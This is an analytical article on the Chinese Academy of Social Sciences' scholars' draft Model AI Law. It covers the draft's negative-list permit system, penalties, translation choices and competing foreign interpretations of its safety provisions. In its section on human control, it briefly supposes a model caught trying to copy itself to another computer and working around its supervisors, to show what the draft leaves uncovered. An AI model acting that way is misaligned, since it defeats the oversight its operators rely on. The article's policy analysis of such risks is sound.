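# The CASS Model AI Law in English: translations and foreign readings, 2023–2026

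## The draft law that foreign readers were given in August 2023

The Model AI Law is a proposal for a national artificial intelligence law in China. Legal scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research academy, led the work and published version 1.0 on 15 August 2023. It has no legal force and was never a government text. Its subtitle marks it as an "expert suggestion draft", a complete bill, with chapters, articles and penalties, that scholars write to inform legislators.

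The State Council, China's cabinet, had announced work on an AI law in June 2023, but no official text existed. Outsiders read the CASS draft closely because it was the first full attempt by Chinese scholars and they had little else to read. In *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, a later revision, Zhou, Cao and colleagues call their project China's first systematic legislative prototype for governing AI.

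DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) introduced foreign readers to version 1.0. DigiChina is a Stanford University project that publishes translations and analysis of Chinese technology policy. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance, led the translation and described the draft in the first issue of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China #1*. Five weeks earlier, Matt Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, had explained how Chinese scholars, companies and ministries turn ideas into AI rules.

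### What the State Council had announced

The announcement contained less than much of the reporting on it suggested. The State Council released its 2023 legislative plan on 6 June. The State Council's attached list of projects and drafting bodies, *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), begins with 17 bills due to go to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, and gives the ministry or agency responsible for drafting each one. The AI law is among the next 34 bills, between a broadcasting law and a law on pharmacists. These bills are all "in preparation" for submission, and the list gives no drafting body for any of them.

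The State Council's English announcement (2023) covered only the 17 and did not mention AI. Two days later, the state newspaper Global Times reported in *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) that a draft "will be submitted" during 2023, which goes well beyond the plan. Sheehan was closer when he wrote that the government would begin preparations that year.

By August 2023, China already had binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, most of them from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Sheehan calls these rules "vertical" because each one deals with a group of related applications, and the regulator issues another when a gap appears. The Chinese scholars he followed expected the AI law to be "horizontal", a single statute that would cover the whole field and build on the existing rules, and the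 CASS team tried to write one.

### What a scholars' draft can and cannot do

Ministries and agencies were to write all 17 of the bills at the top of the 2023 list, but scholars also propose drafts. They usually produce two or three before an important law passes, according to a 2024 Global Times report on a rival AI draft. Sheehan places scholars in the "world of ideas", where academics, journalists and company lobbyists argue over a problem before officials write the rule. He found that provisions in Chinese AI regulations often originate with think tanks or academics, and that the debate on AI was unusually open, partly because ministries had not yet developed interests to defend. A scholars' draft could therefore influence the law, though it was uncertain whether this one would. The obvious precedent also came from CASS.

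In 2003 the State Council Informatization Office commissioned a CASS team to study the protection of personal information. Zhou Hanhua, who led the team, describes what followed in DigiChina's *Top Scholar Zhou Hanhua Illuminates 15+ Years of History* (2021). The scholars finished a draft law in 2005 and published their research in three volumes the next year. A government reorganisation in 2008 moved the work to a bureau inside a ministry, and it lost momentum. Zhou says progress also slowed because, before 2010, cloud computing and big data had not yet caused enough privacy problems to make a law urgent. An official draft came out only in 2020, and the Personal Information Protection Law passed in 2021. Graham Webster, introducing DigiChina's *Forum* on the Model AI Law, observed that technology and law had changed so much in between that little of the 2005 text is visible in the statute.

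Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, take a more favourable view of the same history. They write that expert contributions substantially shaped Chinese lawmaking, and they give this law as their example. Some of them worked on the Model AI Law, so they have a stake in whether expert contributions matter. Their source is the interview with Zhou Hanhua, but he makes a narrower claim, that experts took part in both efforts, in 2005 and again before 2021. Their advice may well have influenced the second effort, but most of the text they wrote for the first did not survive.

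The 2023 draft also started further from government than the 2005 one. It came out of a CASS research project on AI ethics review, and DigiChina's forum reports that the drafters offered it as a reference for legislative work. The project's chair was Zhou Hui (not Zhou Hanhua), deputy director of the academy's Cyber and Information Law Research Office. Webster counted the team among "influential policy thinkers". Concordia AI wrote in a footnote that CASS was prominent, but that observers had not generally regarded it as a key actor in AI policy up to that point. That July, Sheehan's list of scholars who stood out in the AI debate included one from CASS, Sun Ping, but not Zhou Hui.

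The team included people from outside CASS, at least by version 3.0, for which Zhou and colleagues list thirty authors. Those who also wrote the 2025 paper include law lecturers in Shanghai and Guangzhou and the data protection officer of a technology company.

### Principles, a new office and the negative list

Version 1.0 has 73 articles in seven chapters. The first chapter mostly sets out principles. Article 4 calls for AI that serves people and for humans to be able to supervise and control it continuously. Article 5 asks for measures to ensure the *anquan* of AI, a Chinese word that covers both "safety" and "security". Article 14 repeats the familiar content rules, including adherence to socialist core values and a ban on generating material that incites subversion.

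Article 12 proposes a new regulator, the National AI Office, in charge of both developing and managing AI. Other ministries and the relevant military departments would cooperate with it. This was a bold proposal from scholars, since the CAC had led on AI rules until then. Sheehan had already wondered whether the CAC could keep that lead once regulation moved away from online content, its speciality.

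Eight articles on promoting AI come next, before any on restricting it. They provide for public computing power, shared data, university programmes and state investment, and encourage government agencies to try the technology first. Foundation models, which developers train on broad data and can adapt to many uses, first appear in Article 17, as something for the state to support and protect.

The main regulatory tool, set out in Article 23, is a "negative list" of AI products and services that the state would keep. A company could develop or offer anything on the list if it first got a government permit, although the name suggests a list of bans. Anything not on the list would only need to be filed, or registered, with the regulator.

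The draft leaves the list for the regulator to write, publish at least six months before the law took effect (Article 73) and revise periodically. Article 23 sets two criteria: how much the AI matters to economic and social development, and how much harm would follow if someone attacked, tampered with, destroyed, illegally obtained or illegally used it. The second criterion covers harm from people who attack or misuse a system, but not harm from accidents or from systems that slip out of their operators' control.

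### Applying for a permit

Suppose a company in Shenzhen wants to build software that balances the load on a regional power grid, and the first negative list covers such software. Under Article 24, the company needs a permit before it starts research and development, and also to offer the product.

It must first be eligible. Article 25 sets these conditions:

- The applicant is a legal person established in China, and the main person in charge is a Chinese citizen. A foreign company would presumably have to apply through a Chinese subsidiary with a Chinese citizen at its head.
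- It has staff who know quality control, safety assurance, human supervision and compliance. The English has "expert personnel" here; the Chinese asks for full-time staff, in proportion to the risk.
- It has working systems for quality management, network data security and ethics review.
- It has technical measures that keep the AI safe and controllable, and an emergency plan suited to the risks.
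- It has adequate premises, facilities and money, and meets any further conditions in other laws.

The company then submits proof of all this under Article 26, along with a catalogue of technical documents and a security assessment report. This is awkward for a developer because the permit has to come before the research, yet the application includes an assessment of the AI. No article explains how to assess something that the company is not yet allowed to start building.

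Article 27 gives the regulator 10 working days for a preliminary review, in which it checks the papers and can ask for corrections. If the company fails to supply them without a proper reason, the application lapses. If the papers are complete, the regulator must decide within 45 days of accepting the application, a period that includes the preliminary review. It can take 10 more days with the approval of the official in charge, but must then tell the company why. If these are calendar days, a complete application accepted on 1 March would get a decision by 15 April, or by 25 April with the extension. The regulator must give any refusal in writing, with reasons.

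A permit covers a stated period and scope, and under Article 29 the company must apply again whenever a technical improvement, a new use or a new group of users changes the risk. For companies that update their software every few weeks, this could become the heaviest burden in the chapter. The regulator can suspend a permit after a major security incident or repeated penalties, and can revoke it if the company does not fix the problems.

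If the grid software is not on the negative list, the company can build it and put it on the market without asking for permission. Within 10 working days after launch, it files its name and contact details, the product's name and field of use, the types of algorithm and a safety self-assessment (Article 44). If the papers are complete, the authority has 30 working days to issue a filing number (Article 45), and the product can stay on sale meanwhile. How strict the law is in practice therefore depends largely on how long the negative list turns out to be.

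### Duties, penalties and foreign states

Companies still have obligations after filing. Version 1.0 divides these between developers, who design and train AI, and providers, who offer it to customers or the public. Most fall on providers, who must tell users that they are dealing with an AI, explain decisions that seriously affect them, report security incidents and audit themselves every two years. Developers have their own risk management duties and must help providers meet theirs. If a fault arose during development, the developer must warn the other providers and suspend the product until the problem is solved.

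Article 43 gives developers of foundation models extra duties, whether or not their product is on the negative list. The draft does not define "foundation model". Developers must manage risks to national security, the public interest, individual rights and economic order. They must set fair rules for the companies that build on their model and stop serving any that seriously break the law. They must also issue a social responsibility report every year and set up an independent body, with mostly outside members, to supervise development.

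In the Chinese text of Article 71, a "developer" is someone who does *only* research and development. Under a literal reading, a company that trains a foundation model and also sells access to it would be a provider and would escape Article 43, which the drafters are very unlikely to have intended.

Article 50 requires providers of products on the negative list to ensure that people can intervene or take over at any time while the product is running autonomously. For other products, the draft has only the general principle of human control in Article 4.

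The difference matters for penalties, because Article 61 covers violations of Articles 34 to 51, which include the takeover duty and the foundation model rules but not the principle of human control. A company that breaks these rules faces an order to correct the problem, a warning, confiscation of its illegal gains and suspension of the service. If it refuses to comply, it can be fined up to one million RMB. In serious cases the maximum fine is 50 million RMB or 4% of the previous year's revenue. The article has no rule for choosing between these two limits; 4% is the larger amount when revenue exceeds 1.25 billion RMB. The regulator would draw up a list of minor offences that carry no penalty (Article 55), and a company whose compliance programme passes an evaluation can avoid administrative punishment (Article 69).

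Two articles deal with foreign actors. Article 59 lets the regulator restrict or ban AI activities in China by foreign organisations or individuals who harm Chinese citizens, national security or public interests. The regulator does this by putting them on "a Negative List", which is confusing because the draft uses the same term for the products that need permits. Article 60 lets China take reciprocal measures against any country that discriminates against it in AI research, investment or trade.

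The draft still contained errors in its references to other articles. Article 63 sets a fine of up to 4% of revenue for working without a permit, but it cites Article 32, which gives the public a right to ask the regulator for explanations, instead of Article 24, which contains the prohibition. The general penalty clause starts at Article 34 and so omits Article 33, which requires safety testing before release. Both errors are in the Chinese original, so they were not introduced in translation. The drafting team had said at the outset that it expected to revise the draft into a version 2.0.

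## The English translation and the first readings of how China would regulate AI

Foreign readers who did not know Chinese depended on one English text of version 1.0. Concordia AI organised the translation, and Kwan Yee Ng and Jason Zhou edited it, with contributions from Ben Murphy, translation manager at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET); Rogier Creemers, who studies Chinese technology policy at Leiden University; and Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer at Bird & Bird. DigiChina published it as a "guest translation" and noted that it had not edited the text for accuracy or house style. It printed the full Chinese text underneath, so readers of Chinese can check the English.

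Jason Zhou and Dorwart also wrote for DigiChina's forum on the draft, so two of the forum's five contributors had worked on the wording they were explaining.

The English translation reliably shows how the draft is organised, but in several places it changes how strict a duty sounds or who owes it.

### "Should", "safety" and other choices

The Chinese text states most of its duties with *yingdang* (应当), the usual way to impose an obligation in a Chinese statute. The translators mostly wrote "should", which in everyday English is closer to advice. CSET used "shall" in its translation, edited by Murphy, of a rival draft by the scholars Zhang, Yang and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024).

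The softer "should" could mislead a company's lawyers. Under Article 24, a permit "should be obtained" before anyone develops a product on the negative list, and under Article 34 providers "should" report security incidents to the authorities. Both are mandatory, since the next sentence of Article 24 prohibits work without a permit and Article 61 sets fines for failing to report.

"Must" translates the same *yingdang* in Article 25, on the conditions for a permit, and Article 30, on displaying the permit number, though a reader might take the few places where "must" appears for the strict rules. The translators also added "should" where the Chinese has no such word. Article 61 reads that an offender "should be ordered" to correct the problem, where in the Chinese the regulator orders the correction.

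The translators explained in a footnote how they translated *anquan*. They used "security" for cybersecurity, data security and social stability, "safety" for AI safety as the international scientific community understands it, and "safety/security" where both seemed intended. CSET's translation has a similar note, but its translator picked one word or the other each time.

The slash at least shows readers that the Chinese is ambiguous. But the method relies on guessing what the drafters meant, and the guesses produced three translations of one Chinese term. *Anquan pinggu* (安全评估) is a "security assessment" in Article 26, a "safety/security evaluation" in Article 39 and a "safety/security assessment" in Article 50, so an English reader could reasonably think these are three different procedures.

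Four other changes affect what the law would do:

| Article | Chinese text | English translation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | People who develop or use AI take measures to explain its purpose, principles and effects | They ensure that its purpose, principles and effects "adhere to" openness, transparency and explainability |
| 43 | Foundation model developers set out the duties of companies that use the model | They set out the duties of developers and providers "of the foundation model" |
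| 64 | A second paragraph lets the regulator cancel a filing, for example when a provider ends its service without deregistering | The paragraph is missing |
| 71 | A developer does only research and development | The term "refers only to" those who do research and development |

The change to Article 43 matters most. In the Chinese text, the developer of a foundation model writes rules for its customers, but in the English translation it appears to write them for itself.

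The missing paragraph of Article 64 also contains a wrong reference, citing Article 42 for the duty to deregister, which is in Article 49. The drafters made both this mistake and the one in Article 63, which sets the penalty for working without a permit. The Chinese text of Article 63 also says "these provisions" (本规定), a term for a lower-ranking kind of regulation, instead of "this law". The drafters may have adapted the clause from an existing regulation and not finished updating it. The translators wrote "this Law", so readers of the English can't see this evidence.

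The team issued version 1.1 on 7 September 2023, about three weeks after the first version. *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023), an entry in the US law firm Akin's online tracker, mentions safety, the division of duties and legal liability, but does not list the changes. No English translation of version 1.1 seems to have appeared, so readers who did not know Chinese could not tell whether the team had corrected its references. The drafters later paid more attention to foreign readers. Global Times reported that version 2.0 would be translated into English, French and Spanish, and Zhou Hui and colleagues published version 3.0 in a multilingual edition.

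### Whether a new office could end the overlap between regulators

Mingli Shi, writing in DigiChina's forum, saw the proposed National AI Office as an attempt to avoid "nine dragons governing water", a Chinese expression for several agencies claiming authority over the same thing. She doubted that a new office would be enough. The Personal Information Protection Law already required the CAC to coordinate privacy regulation, yet the market regulator, the industry ministry, the police ministry and others still supervise parts of it. She thought the office would need explicit powers to investigate, make rules and enforce them, and that the law would also have to limit the existing agencies.

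Article 51 of the draft lets the office make rules and investigate violations, and other articles let it summon companies, suspend their activities and fine them. But no article takes any power away from another agency. Under Article 12, other departments continue to act "based on their respective responsibilities", and Articles 39, 40 and 52 leave safety assessments, ethics reviews and national security reviews to "relevant national regulations".

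The draft is also unclear about where companies send incident reports and filings. It says only "the competent authority" (主管机关), without the words "national AI" that identify the new office elsewhere. Shi's doubts were justified, because the phrase could refer to the local AI authorities that Article 12 also mentions or to another ministry.

She was less accurate about the negative list. She fairly warned that a long or vague list could hold back the technology, but added that the draft "lacks details or criteria" for it. Article 23 does give criteria (importance and potential harm), but they are too broad to predict what would be on the list, and no article names a sector or sets a threshold. For example, a bank's fraud detector and a navigation app are both useful, and both could do harm if hacked.

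The first criterion may even work against the drafters' wish to protect innovation, because the case for requiring a permit gets stronger as a product becomes more important to the economy.

### Two sets of rules for the same company

The drafters appear to have borrowed these criteria from Article 21 of the 2021 Data Security Law, which uses nearly the same wording to grade data by its importance and by the harm that tampering, leaks or illegal use would cause.

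The borrowing supports Dorwart's main point in the forum, that the draft would overlap with China's data laws. He thought companies could fit some of the new duties into what they already do, such as keeping records, assessing impacts and appointing responsible staff. He expected more trouble from duplicate filings and security assessments. He also saw a problem in dividing liability with "entrusted processors", companies that handle personal data on another company's behalf.

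Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from early 2024, describes the existing algorithm registry run by the Cyberspace Administration of China. Companies with algorithms that can influence public opinion must register the form of their service, its field of application, the type of algorithm and a self-evaluation report. Article 44 of the Model AI Law would require almost exactly the same information, and no article allows one filing to count for both. As written, the law would require a company with a video recommendation app to file twice.

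Dorwart also pointed to automated decisions that harm individuals. The Personal Information Protection Law already covers these, although he knew of no case of anyone enforcing its rules. The two texts overlap less than they seem to, because Article 36 of the Model AI Law gives the right to demand an explanation, when AI has a large effect on an individual's interests, to "AI users", whom Article 71 defines as people or organisations that make use of AI.

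If a bank buys software that rejects loan applications, the bank is the user and the rejected applicant arguably is not. On a literal reading, only the bank can demand an explanation from the software company. The applicant would have to rely on the Personal Information Protection Law, which lets individuals ask for an explanation and refuse decisions made by automated means alone.

Dorwart understated the licensing burden. He wrote that some services would need a licence "before deploying to market", but Article 24 requires a permit before research and development as well.

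### Who answers for a model, and what happens if it is free

Qiheng Chen's contribution to the forum dealt with the AI supply chain, from the companies that train models to the companies that build products on them. The binding generative AI rules put both kinds of company into one category, "providers". Chen thought the Model AI Law was a major improvement because it gave most duties to the companies that sell products but required model developers to help them.

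For example, a start-up might build a recruitment tool on a large company's model. If the start-up has to explain a decision under Article 36 or assess risks under Article 38, the large company must cooperate or risk a fine. Chen expected this duty to stop developers from avoiding responsibility through contracts or by citing business secrets.

That reading was too optimistic. Article 38 makes developers share their risk records only "while guaranteeing that trade secrets are protected", and the draft has no procedure for deciding what counts as a secret. In the Chinese text, Article 43 lets the foundation model developer set out its customers' duties, which readers of the English translation would probably miss. The developer must be fair and must not abuse a dominant market position, but the start-up would still have to accept terms that the larger company wrote.

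Chen has a stronger case against the draft's treatment of open-source models, which developers publish for others to download and adapt. Article 16 encourages open-source platforms and communities, but the draft does not reduce the duties of people who publish such models. Under Article 71, anyone who offers AI to the public is a provider, whether or not they do it for money.

A student who posts a free model online would therefore seem to be a provider. The student would have to file it within 10 working days, with a safety self-assessment, and audit it at least every two years. Article 47 also requires providers to keep the logs their product generates, but these would be on the computers of people who had downloaded the model. The student would have to give 30 working days' notice before withdrawing the model.

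Chen warned that researchers might lack the resources to meet such requirements. The Asia Society paper raises the same problem with the binding generative AI rules and adds that open-source developers usually know little about how others use their models.

### Forecasts of the law, and confusion with rules already in force

The practical effect of these provisions depended on the official law. Graham Webster, introducing DigiChina's forum, called the connection between the draft and any eventual law "uncertain". He wrote that scholars' drafts sometimes feed directly into legislation, but that the process sometimes falters.

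The articles support his caution. Article 72 leaves the date of entry into force blank. Article 73 requires the regulator to publish the negative list at least six months before that date, but the regulator did not exist in 2023. The government would have to set it up before the law that gives it its powers took effect, and scholars could only recommend doing so.

Some analysts were much more confident. Oxford Analytica's *China's AI law would focus on industry applications* treated the draft as a signal of the coming legislation. FA Magazine reprinted the article as *China's AI Law Will Focus On Industry Applications*, changing "would" to "will". Oxford Analytica predicted that many of the draft's core elements "will be included in the final AI law", and expected a bill to reach the legislature by the end of 2023 and take about a year to pass.

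Its precedent was the Personal Information Protection Law, because earlier scholarly work had contained most of that law's fundamental principles. Webster had used the same history as a warning, because so little of the 2005 text survived. Both descriptions could be true, since general principles can outlast a draft's wording by years. But that is a weak reason to expect a particular permit system or a new regulator to survive.

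By early 2024 the timetable looked doubtful, with Asia Society reporting that the first official draft might not appear until late that year. Its paper claimed only that the Model AI Law "could become a key input", because officials respected CASS. It also listed the draft under "views from civil society", even though CASS is a state academy.

The team released the draft on 15 August 2023, the day the CAC's binding rules on generative AI took effect, so readers could easily have mistaken it for law. Trivium China's *An artificial artificial intelligence law* (2023), a consultancy's briefing from that week, called the text a "hypothetical draft" that policymakers had not written. Also on 15 August, Teng (2023) explained the 24 binding rules in Hong Kong Free Press and noted that they targeted services for the general public.

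Specialist legal sources also generally distinguished between the two. Akin labelled version 1.1 a "Draft of Expert Suggestions" that supported legislative work. *Regulating AI in China* (McLellan, Leung and Qu, 2024) described the filing duties already in force, then the State Council's plan and the two groups that had responded to it. MLex's legal news report *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) presented version 2.0 as a proposal from academics.

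Loose use of the word "law" caused more confusion. In autumn 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published *AISN #24* of its AI Safety Newsletter with the heading "China's New AI Law". The heading referred to the generative AI rules, which are regulations, not a statute, and the newsletter did not mention the CASS draft. The following year, CSET introduced its translation of the draft by Zhang and colleagues as a "preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law". This made the draft sound official, although its title identified it as a scholars' draft.

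According to Asia Society, the binding rules do not apply to research and development or to services that are not open to the public. The Model AI Law has no such exemptions, so a company that mistook it for the law in force might have held back research that needed no permit.

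## What the draft was taken to show about Chinese concern over AI safety, 2023–2024

In mid-2023, foreign observers could not easily tell whether Chinese scientists and officials shared the growing Western worry that frontier AI models, the most capable ones, could help people cause mass harm or that people could lose control of them. Concordia AI thought the Model AI Law partly answered this question. It argued this in the first issue of its newsletter and in Jason Zhou's piece for DigiChina's forum, and it mentioned the draft again that October in a long report on AI safety in China.

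### Concordia AI's evidence

The newsletter claimed only that the provisions "demonstrate worries about some frontier AI risks". It relied mainly on the extra duties for foundation model developers in Article 43 and on two provisions that it read as signs of worry about losing control of AI. The first is Article 25, whose permit conditions include "safe and controllable" technical measures and staff who understand human supervision, and the second is the human takeover duty in Article 50.

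Concordia AI's newsletter also counted the duty to report safety incidents, the regulator's power to summon companies and require audits, and state support for research on monitoring and assessing AI. It cited a statement that the drafters published with the text as well. According to Concordia AI, the statement refers to the "emergent" properties of models, meaning unplanned abilities that appear as models grow. Concordia AI took this to mean that the drafters were "somewhat concerned" about dangerous capabilities. However, researchers also use "emergent" for welcome surprises, and the word does not appear in any of the 73 articles.

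Jason Zhou concluded in the forum that the articles on foundation models and human control were "further evidence of a degree of convergence" between Chinese and international experts. He wrote "further" because Concordia AI was already collecting statements by Chinese experts, some of them much more direct than the draft. The same newsletter reported that China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, had told the Security Council that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Zeng Yi, a scientist who advises the Chinese government, had told the same meeting that AI carried a risk of human extinction.

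Concordia AI qualified its reading heavily. It wrote that the draft "largely orients around promoting AI innovation", that the risk assessments probably dealt with cybersecurity, data security, privacy and discrimination, and that CASS had not been a key actor in AI policy. Jason Zhou called the draft "hazy" about which capabilities counted as high risk. The October report said that China had regulatory tools it could use against frontier risks but was not using them for that purpose, and that the draft would supplement the existing algorithm registry with licences for riskier AI. This suggests the draft could have been useful for frontier safety, but it is little evidence of what the drafters feared.

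### Praise for ignoring the apocalypse

Johanna Costigan, a writer and editor, liked the draft for almost the opposite reason. She agreed in DigiChina's forum that Chinese researchers had much the same concerns as their foreign counterparts, but she meant concerns about how to make money from AI while keeping it safe, "or appearing to". She contrasted the draft with two open letters from 2023, one signed by Elon Musk that called for a pause in AI development, and one signed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on reducing AI risk. Costigan thought the letters treated AI as a "faraway meteor" instead of a product that companies had built and sold, which drew attention away from the harm it was already doing. She hoped the official law would keep the draft's transparency and "immediacy".

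The articles mostly deal with the kind of problem she had in mind. Besides the duties to disclose and explain AI, developers must prevent harmful bias (Article 37), and everyone must consider the needs of children, older people and people with disabilities (Article 8). No article mentions human extinction, biological weapons or models that deceive their developers.

Her contrast with the letters is less convincing. An open letter can simply state a fear, but a bill needs duties that a regulator can enforce, so leaving extinction out of a bill is not much evidence of its drafters' views. The letters were also not purely Western, since Zeng Yi signed the same statement as Altman.

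Costigan quoted one of the drafters, Wang Jun, on their motives. Wang argued that consumers' distrust was limiting the AI industry and that clear obligations could "significantly improve the business environment". Jason Zhou, working from the drafters' written explanation, reported that they wanted the negative list to balance safety and development, with safety as the bottom line. The two accounts are compatible, since a company that wants customers to trust its product has a commercial reason to make it safe, but neither mentions catastrophic risk.

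In DigiChina's published translation, companies need a permit for products and services on the negative list and must file the rest. Costigan was therefore wrong to describe it as a list of "AI firms and services that are off-limits", with everything else allowed. The list does not cover firms, and Hunter Dorwart correctly wrote in the same forum that there was "no list of prohibited applications". The regulator could presumably refuse all permits for a very dangerous kind of AI, but the draft does not name any kind it must refuse.

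### Where Article 43 came from

Article 43 singles out the models that worried people abroad, so it looks like the best evidence for the safety reading, but much of it closely follows Article 58 of China's 2021 Personal Information Protection Law, which DigiChina has also published in English. Article 58 sets special duties for internet platforms with many users and a complex business.

| Subject | Article 58: large internet platforms | Article 43: foundation model developers |
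|---|---|---|
| Internal systems | A compliance system for protecting personal information | Systems for managing security risks, models and data |
| Outside supervision | An independent body, with mainly outside members, supervises the protection of personal information | An independent body, with mainly outside members, supervises the model's research and development |
| Rules for other businesses | Open and fair platform rules set out the data duties of businesses on the platform | Open and fair rules of use set out the duties of businesses that use the model; no abuse of a dominant market position |
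| Serious violators | The platform stops serving them | The developer stops serving them |
| Public reporting | Regular social responsibility reports | A social responsibility report every year |
| Help for others | None | The developer helps other developers and providers meet their duties |

Everything in Article 58 has a counterpart in Article 43, often in nearly the same words. The drafters changed the subject from personal information to AI models and added a few duties.

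Concordia AI also made the outside supervision sound stronger than it is. Its newsletter and Jason Zhou's forum piece both described the yearly report as the work of the independent body. Under the draft law's article, the independent body supervises development, but the developer publishes its own report.

The borrowing goes beyond Article 43. Article 34, on incidents, follows Article 57 of the privacy law, which sets out what companies must report after a data leak. Under both, a company that has effectively prevented the harm does not have to notify the people affected, unless the regulator disagrees. Article 54, on summoning companies and ordering audits, follows Article 64 of the privacy law. The general fines also match, except that the maximum is 5% of annual revenue in the privacy law and 4% in the draft. Concordia AI had included Articles 34 and 54 in its list of provisions on frontier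 risk, but the privacy law already applied much the same rules to ordinary data leaks, such as a shopping app leaking its customers' addresses.

Chinese lawyers call Article 58 the "gatekeeper clause", as Yin (2025) explains in *个人信息守门人的角色定位与制度机理*, an article on how the clause is supposed to work. A regulator cannot monitor every business on a large platform, so the law makes the platform do some of the monitoring. The same reasoning applies to a company whose model thousands of other firms use in their products. Qiheng Chen made this connection in 2023, writing in DigiChina's forum that the draft recognised the "gate-keeper" role of foundation model providers. Concordia AI, in its newsletter, explained the extra duties by the models' "key role in the industry chain", which is also an argument about market position.

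Zhou Hui, who led the drafting team, later developed the comparison himself. In *人工智能基础模型安全风险的平台治理* (2024), an article on using platforms to govern the safety risks of foundation models, he describes these models as a new kind of infrastructure platform that can pass risks on to society through the products built on them. He wants the platforms to find, assess and reduce those risks.

Article 43 was most likely meant to make powerful suppliers responsible for what happens further down the supply chain. A rule written mainly for frontier risk would probably have set duties by a model's capability or required tests for dangerous abilities. Article 43 does neither, and a university laboratory with a small foundation model would have the same duties as the largest company in the country.

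Lawyers reuse clauses that legislators have already accepted, whatever problem they are working on, so copying from a privacy law does not prove that the drafters were indifferent to severe risks. They also extended supervision to research and development, where many frontier risks would first appear, and the duty to manage risks to national security and the public interest could cover a model that helps someone build a weapon. But that list of protected interests is standard in Chinese data law. The State Council's *网络数据安全管理条例*, its regulations on network data security, grade data by potential harm to nearly the same interests. Zhou Hui's article discusses the difficulty of assessing risks and the shortage of computing power for tests, but he published it a year after version 1.0, so it is weak evidence of what the drafters had in mind in 2023.

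Article 58 was also a poor model for anyone who wanted strict oversight. Yin writes that more than three years after the privacy law took effect, most of its rules were working in practice but the gatekeeper clause was not, partly because its wording was so abstract. The Cyberspace Administration of China did not release draft rules for the outside supervisory bodies until 12 September 2025, according to Clifford Chance's *China consults on the Provisions on the Establishment of Personal Information Protection* (2025). MLex's *China drafts rules for personal-data oversight committees for large platforms* (2025) reports that the draft rules cover the outside members' qualifications, terms and dismissal, and the committee's powers and duty to report to regulators.

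Article 43 does not specify who chooses the members of the outside body, or whether they could stop a company from training a model they thought was dangerous. Under its wording, a developer could appoint its own supervisors and ignore their advice.

### What "human control" covers

The takeover duty in Article 50 applies only to listed products in operation. If the list covered driverless taxis, the operator would need a way for a person to stop or take over a taxi at any moment. The operator of an unlisted general chatbot would have no such duty, even if the chatbot ran on the most capable model in China.

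The human takeover duty also does not cover a model still in the laboratory. Article 42's extra duties for developers of products on the list include technical documents, quality management and safety evaluations, but not human takeover. A developer that found its model trying to copy itself to another computer during a test would have to look to the general rules on risk. Many worries about losing control concern cases like this, in which a system works around the people supervising it.

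Article 50 is still a demanding rule for the products it covers. It requires the provider to "ensure" that people can intervene, so a provider that could not guarantee this would break the law by running the product. The article includes no method for meeting this standard when a system is faster or more capable than the person watching it.

Article 4 applies the principle of human control to all AI. An expert committee under the science ministry had already said that humans should keep control over AI in a 2021 set of ethical norms, which Sheehan listed in his July 2023 paper. The CASS team therefore repeated a principle that had some official backing and turned part of it into an enforceable duty. This was a real step, but a smaller one than English readers might have assumed if they thought the idea came from the draft.

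The phrase "safe and controllable" in Article 25 is even more ambiguous. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, writes that Chinese leaders had for years called for AI that was "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and that the context suggested they meant national security and China's own control over the technology, not the technical safety of AI systems. He was not discussing the CASS draft, but his explanation fits Article 25 quite well, since the same list of conditions requires a company established in China and a Chinese citizen in charge. The requirement for staff trained in human supervision is better evidence for Concordia AI's reading, because it clearly concerns people overseeing machines.

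### One organisation as translator and interpreter

Concordia AI organised the English translation of the draft and produced the most detailed safety reading of it. It advises on AI safety and promotes international cooperation on the subject, so it had a professional interest in finding common ground between Chinese and foreign experts.

The translation could have encouraged that reading. Article 25 in DigiChina's published text calls for staff with knowledge of "safety assurance", and a reader who remembered the translators' footnote on *anquan* would connect this with frontier AI. The Chinese term, *anquan baozhang* (安全保障), could just as easily refer to ordinary security.

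Other translation choices weaken the safety reading. The Chinese text of Article 50 refers to products running "autonomously" (自主), which the English weakens to "automated operation". The English version of Article 26 requires an AI "security assessment", where "safety" was also a possible translation. The wording shows no consistent attempt to exaggerate the draft's concern about frontier AI.

Concordia AI's choice of subject probably had more influence. Its newsletter is mainly about extreme risks, and Concordia AI told readers it would concentrate on how the draft treated those risks. Mingli Shi, Dorwart and Chen read the same text for the forum, and none of them discussed loss of control. Someone who read the translation, the newsletter and Jason Zhou's piece might have thought that three separate sources agreed, but all three came largely from one organisation.

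### What Sheehan did and did not say

Readers can easily misuse Matt Sheehan's work to argue that the draft was important. His July 2023 paper describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. In it, an event or a new technology creates a problem, the priorities of Xi Jinping and the Communist Party define it, scholars, journalists and companies debate solutions in the "world of ideas", and the party and state bureaucracies write the rule. Sheehan stressed that proposals can move back and forth between the layers. He expected a national AI law and thought a draft could appear in late 2023 or 2024, followed by six to eighteen months of revision.

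The CASS draft appeared five weeks later and seemed to fit neatly into the third layer of Sheehan's funnel. But Sheehan built the funnel by starting with finished regulations and tracing their parts backwards. Failed proposals would rarely show up in it, so it can't be used to estimate how likely such a proposal was to become law.

Sheehan's next paper, *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), gives a better idea of what tends to survive by following the rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. In September 2020 a magazine exposé, based partly on sociologists' research, described how delivery apps pushed riders to break traffic laws. Within a year, the internet regulator's draft rules included a protection for workers whose schedules are set by algorithms. The technology company Tencent promoted "deep synthesis" as a more neutral term than "deepfakes", and the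 regulator adopted it in 2022. In both cases outsiders contributed a single provision or term, which is much easier than supplying a whole law, as some scholars hoped to do.

That paper does not mention the Model AI Law. It says only that China was "debating whether to create" a national AI law, which is less confident than his forecast seven months earlier.

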